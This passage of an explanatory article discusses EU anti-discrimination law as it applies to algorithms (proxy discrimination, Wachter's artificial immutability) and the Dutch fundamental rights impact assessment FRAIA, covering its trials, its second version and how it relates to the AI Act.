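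Zuiderveen Borgesius had instead proposed separate rules for each sector in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, first published in 2020. The two ideas are compatible. For example, a rule for insurers could ban the use of house numbers, and the general clause would cover practices no one had foreseen.

Gerards has since returned to equality law more generally. Her peer-reviewed publications from 2023 to 2026 on Utrecht University's list include a 2023 chapter on the grounds newly added to Article 1 of the Constitution and a 2025 chapter comparing how the two European courts deal with discrimination. None of the titles from those years mentions AI or algorithms.

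### Is a proxy direct discrimination?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth object to treating discrimination by algorithms mainly as indirect discrimination. This approach is undesirable and relies on too narrow an idea of direct discrimination, according to the abstract of a talk by Binns at the UT Austin School of Information.

A British case from 1990 shows how direct discrimination could be understood more broadly. Eastleigh council let people of pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Peter James had to pay at 61 while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords called this direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. If a company's algorithm used a feature that matched a protected group this exactly, the company's good intentions would not be a defence either. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues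 (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that the company also generally could not argue that the algorithm was proportionate.

It is less clear that this would help the electricity customers, because a tenth of the group does not have dark skin and so the match is not exact. The company's reasons could still make the discrimination direct. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters in a mainly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, too high for residents to read. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. But the company in the example does not know its customers' skin colour.

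Gerards and Xenidis also accept that a proxy can be so close to a protected ground that using it is direct discrimination, but they disagree with the other three about how often this will happen. They think the concept is hard to apply to algorithms because algorithms usually combine many variables. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* supports the broader view with the Court of Justice's case law on criteria "inextricably linked" to a protected ground, but this argument works only if someone can detect and understand the proxy.

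Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's general clause would also give companies a defence, which the stricter approach would not. The stricter approach is better for an algorithm that in effect selects by race or sex, because a company should not escape the ban by using a different label for the same people. The general clause would still allow that approach as long as the directives remained in force beside it.

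### Wachter on groups created by algorithms

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute is more concerned with people like those in the mixed group. The law protects a group created by an algorithm only if someone can link it to an already protected group. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter considers such links rare in practice. She agrees with Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius that the law should cover more than the traditional grounds, but for a different reason.

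Wachter argues that an algorithm can make a changeable characteristic unchangeable in practice. A customer could sell her car to get a lower deposit, but she has no reason to if she doesn't know that the car matters, and selling it may not help if the algorithm uses something else next month. Wachter therefore wants the law to give more weight to whether people have control over the criteria and can still achieve important goals in life.

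Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that a lack of control over a characteristic is a good test. Music schools select by talent, which people cannot choose, and few object. People could in theory change their religion, yet the law protects it. The two scholars would rather ask whether a characteristic is irrelevant to the decision, or whether the distinction reflects prejudice or harms a vulnerable group. They were discussing traditional grounds, not Wachter's theory, which deals with a lack of control that the algorithm creates.

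The two approaches could lead to different results if the electricity company's statistics were sound and the mixed group was not especially poor. Under the semi-closed list, the company would have a fair chance of keeping its deposit. In Wachter's view, the customers would still have a complaint, because they could not have known what the company was looking at or done anything about it.

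## What is the impact assessment she helped to write, and does it work?

FRAIA is a questionnaire that officials discuss as a team, preferably before their organisation starts using an algorithm. They work out which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and whether its benefits justify those effects. Officials who tried FRAIA mostly found the discussions useful, but the published trials did not measure whether it protects the people the algorithms affect.

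### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch interior ministry asked for an AI impact assessment in 2020. In the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Data School as ethical guide for the digital government* (2022), Iris Muis, one of FRAIA's developers, cites the childcare benefits scandal as an example of why the government had to watch its algorithms more closely.

In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who had made a small mistake, or could not prove they had paid their share of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole year's benefits. Many ended up deep in debt. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning algorithm to choose applications for extra checks. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this indicator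 discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The algorithm caused only part of the harm. It helped to choose whom to check, but officials demanded the money back under a very strict reading of the law, which the judges of the Council of State accepted until October 2019. An assessment of the software alone would have missed the harm caused by that reading.

### Who wrote it

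Gerards wrote the first version with Muis, Mirko Tobias Schäfer (co-founder of Utrecht's Data School) and Arthur Vankan (a digital technology consultant). They tested it in early 2021 with Amsterdam, Rotterdam, the national office for identity data and the tax authority, and it came out later that year.

The English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), credits its four authors jointly, but Gerards's influence is easy to see in the part on fundamental rights. The notes there cite her doctoral thesis for a way to assess unequal treatment. They also describe the three grades of seriousness as loosely based on the thesis and two other works, one of them also hers.

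### Why, what and how

In part 1 the team explains why it wants an algorithm and why a method without one would not be enough. The aim has to be specific enough to check later. "Protection of national security" is too vague on its own, but a team could aim to save the work of four full-time employees next year by analysing texts automatically. The team also names the person who is ultimately responsible and the law that allows the algorithm. If the algorithm affects people's fundamental rights and has no proper legal basis, the authority can't use it.

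Part 2 is about the data and the algorithm itself. It gives the example of a neural network that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to recognise the background, because most of the huskies in its training pictures stood on grass and most of the wolves in snow. A fraud algorithm can go wrong in the same way if it learns from past cases that officials found by checking some neighbourhoods more than others. The team also considers how accurate the algorithm is and whether people can understand how it works.

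In part 3 the team discusses what officials will do with the results, including whether they can depart from the algorithm's advice and whether they will in practice. People tend to believe a computer too easily. The team also decides what to tell the public and how to keep checking the algorithm after the first months, when attention often fades.

### The fundamental rights part

Part 4 has seven steps. In the first three, the team finds out which rights are at stake, which laws apply and how serious the interference is. The last four correspond to the four questions of the proportionality test.

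The third step matters most, because the team grades the interference red, yellow or green, and the grade determines how good its answers to the later questions have to be. The grading resembles the choice between strict and lenient review in Gerards's model for equality cases. An interference is more serious the closer it comes to the core of a right. With freedom of movement, for example, a full lockdown enforced by fines is red, a partial lockdown with fines for some violations is yellow, and a duty to report an event in advance is green.

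The impact assessment includes a "completely fictitious" example, an algorithm for finding social security fraud, but leaves some of the example's answers open. The following version is also invented, including its figures. A city can check 500 people on benefits each year. It finds 25 cases of fraud if it picks people at random and 50 if it uses the algorithm. People of foreign origin make up 30 per cent of those on benefits but 60 per cent of those the algorithm picks.

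| Step | What the team works out | The fraud algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Fundamental right** | Which rights does the algorithm affect? | Equal treatment, data protection and the right to an effective remedy. |
| **2. Specific legislation** | Does a more detailed law apply? | Data protection law covers its subject fully, so the team deals with that right in a separate assessment. Equal treatment law applies too, but indirect discrimination may still have a justification. |
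| **3. Seriousness** | Red, yellow or green? | Red for equal treatment, because the checks can stigmatise people of foreign origin. Green for the right to a remedy, because people can still challenge a decision and get an explanation. |
| **4. Objectives** | What is the algorithm for? | Fighting fraud, using public money well and working efficiently. |
| **5. Suitability** | Does it help to reach the aim? | Yes, it finds twice as many cases. But 450 of the 500 people checked have not committed fraud. |
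| **6. Necessity** | Would something milder do? | The city could check people at random or remove some features from the algorithm. Suppose that both find much less fraud. The algorithm then passes, provided the city also limits the harm. |
| **7. Balance** | Is the gain worth the harm? | No. The city finds 25 more cases, but checks 300 people of foreign origin instead of 150. |

The authors reach the same conclusion in their own example. They think the benefits do not outweigh the harm of the stigma, even if the authority takes steps to reduce it. Another team could decide differently, since the authors admit there are no hard criteria for the final weighing of harms and benefits.

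They also admit that there is no objectively right grade in step 3. This is a bigger problem for FRAIA than for a court, because the officials who want to use the algorithm also help to choose the grade, and so partly decide how strict to be with themselves.

### Fifteen trials

The ministry later paid for trials to promote FRAIA and collect feedback. Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, guided 15 of them. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) dates them to 2023, while the Centre for Digital Humanities says they ran from autumn 2023 to spring 2024.

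Fourteen organisations took part in the trials, The Hague twice. Seven were municipalities, and the others included two provinces, the tax authority, the military police and the Open State Foundation, a non-profit group. The foundation had not finished its trial when the report came out. The algorithms ranged from simple rules to machine learning.

Each trial began with a half-hour introduction. The standard programme then had two sessions of two hours and one of an hour, followed by an evaluation with a fixed list of questions. Between three and twenty people attended each session, and somebody typed the answers into the document on a screen so that everyone could correct them.

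Participants liked hearing how colleagues in other fields looked at the same algorithm. Lawyers and data scientists in the same organisation often knew little about each other's work. According to Straatman and colleagues, sceptics were positive afterwards. Some teams discovered problems that they also had to deal with outside the project.

But participants also found the process slow and some of the questions irrelevant or unclear. They did not always know when an answer was good enough, or why an HR officer should attend. Many questions overlapped with the data protection impact assessment that EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. An outside developer pointed out that a team may not know enough early on to answer properly.

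Five hours was enough for many teams but too short for others. Participants often found part 4 complicated, yet the standard programme left only one hour for it, and in some trials the supervisors prepared it in advance. The Gilde told organisations before the trial that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA. The trials are therefore better evidence of how well FRAIA introduces the subject than of the quality of a finished assessment.

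Nearly all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or were already using. This made it harder to test one of FRAIA's main purposes, which is to raise problems while a team can still easily change its plans.

The organisations had also volunteered. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the feedback more positive and a very controversial algorithm less likely to be included. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and it still struggled to find enough participants after opening the trials to others.

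The report gives no figure for how many algorithms the organisations changed or dropped because of FRAIA. Utrecht University normally had no access to the completed documents, so it could not judge the answers. The evaluators were also not independent. Muis helped to write both FRAIA and the report. According to the Data School's page *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, her colleagues there offer courses and guidance on using FRAIA. The report is still fairly frank about the complaints, so it is a good source on what to improve.

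In *Responsible AI innovation in the public sector* (*Journal of Responsible Technology*, 2025), Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst also offer lessons and recommendations for guiding these assessments. Two of them worked on the trial report, so the article is not an independent test of FRAIA.

### Version 2

Gerards, Muis and Vankan published a second version with Julia Straatman and Max Boiten in February 2026, which responds to many of the complaints. In the Government of the Netherlands' interview *FRAIA in Action*, Straatman says that about three quarters of the original 95 pages were explanation, so the questions are now in a separate document. If a team can't answer a question, it writes down who will find out.

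The explanatory document *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends about six hours for the assessment, spread over several days. HR staff are no longer on the list of participants. A lawyer is essential, and at least two people should understand the technology so that the team does not depend on one expert.

Part 4 now has five sections instead of seven steps. Teams identify the rights, look up specific laws, judge how serious the interference is, consider whether the algorithm will work, and compare it with alternatives. They state the aim in part 1, and the section on alternatives now includes the final weighing.

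The authors explain seriousness with two new examples. One algorithm uses data about people's sexual behaviour to predict whether their blood might carry an infection. This is a serious interference with privacy, because the data are intimate and anyone the algorithm rejects cannot give blood. The other example is an app that suggests a quieter cycling route through a city. Cyclists can ignore it, so it matters less how well the app works. The team has to investigate thoroughly whether the blood algorithm works. If a sufficiently reliable blood test is available, the authority should choose that instead, even if it costs somewhat more.

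Version 2 is stricter about discrimination. If an algorithm distinguishes people on a protected ground, the interference is almost always serious, whatever else is at stake. The authors write that risk profiling by race is virtually never justified.

The newer version is less strict about the legal basis. In version 1, the team had to find a law that clearly allowed the use of an algorithm. Now the law only has to clearly describe the task for which the authority uses the algorithm. This is easier to meet, since a law on benefits may give officials the task of checking claims without mentioning software. But people reading such a law may not realize that an algorithm could select them.

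The authors also say that a team should discuss problems that existed before the algorithm. In the childcare benefits scandal, these would have included the harsh repayment rules. They give separate advice on generative AI. An authority that buys a ready-made chatbot usually cannot find out what data it was trained on, so the team should define specific uses and look for bias in the answers.

### Is it compulsory?

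Straatman and colleagues reported in 2024 that Dutch authorities did not have to use FRAIA. The cabinet had said that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment, but FRAIA is only one way to do that. For AI below the EU's high-risk class, version 2 of FRAIA says that using it may still be advisable if there is a reasonable chance that the system affects fundamental rights.

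Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, but also to some uses by banks and insurers. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

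FRAIA covers more algorithms than Article 27. Suppose an authority investigates everyone whose paperwork contained more than three errors in the past year. A person wrote that rule, so it would probably not count as AI under the Act. It could still do people a lot of harm, and a team can examine it with FRAIA.

The two assessments also differ in what they require. Under Article 27, an organisation must describe how and for how long it will use the system, who might suffer harm, how people will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. FRAIA includes these subjects, and version 2 marks the relevant questions with an icon. But FRAIA also requires users to consider whether the algorithm is necessary and whether its benefits justify the interference with fundamental rights, which Article 27 does not expressly require.

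However, Article 27 requires organisations to report the results to a supervisory authority and FRAIA does not, so completing FRAIA alone is not enough to comply with the Act.

Schäfer and Muis of the Utrecht team presented FRAIA at the European Parliament during the negotiations on the AI Act, according to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*. Straatman later said she would like FRAIA to become a European standard. The EU has to provide its own template but had not done so when Gerards and colleagues wrote version 2. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out elements for a model template, and Pandit and Rintamäki's *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) covers how organisations could reuse their data protection assessments.

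### Could it become paperwork?

An obvious objection to FRAIA is that the authority's own staff answer the questions and decide whether the answers are good enough. No outsider has to approve the result, and the people the algorithm affects may never see it. An authority could complete the whole assessment without changing its plans.

Straatman and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn against treating FRAIA as a "checkbox" and say it is meant to help people discuss an algorithm, not to certify it. If the team finds that the algorithm harms rights disproportionately, that is a reason to change or stop it, but a favourable outcome does not mean the authority should go ahead.

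This is a good reason not to treat a completed FRAIA as proof that an algorithm is acceptable. The FRAIA does not solve the problem of enforcement, because an authority can have an excellent discussion and then ignore it.

According to Straatman, Rotterdam first does a short scan of every algorithm to see whether it needs a FRAIA, and someone has to sign off on the results and is accountable for them. She says many other organisations lack such a process and that FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise.

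Publishing the results would also help. The cabinet has said that authorities can, rather than must, publish them in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. A published FRAIA would show what an authority knew about the risks and which alternatives it had rejected, which could be valuable in court. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a government system for detecting possible welfare fraud, largely because outsiders could not check how it worked.

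Making FRAIA compulsory would bring in authorities that would never volunteer for a trial. But those authorities may be the most likely to fill it in carelessly, so a legal duty would probably need a regulator to read at least some of the answers.
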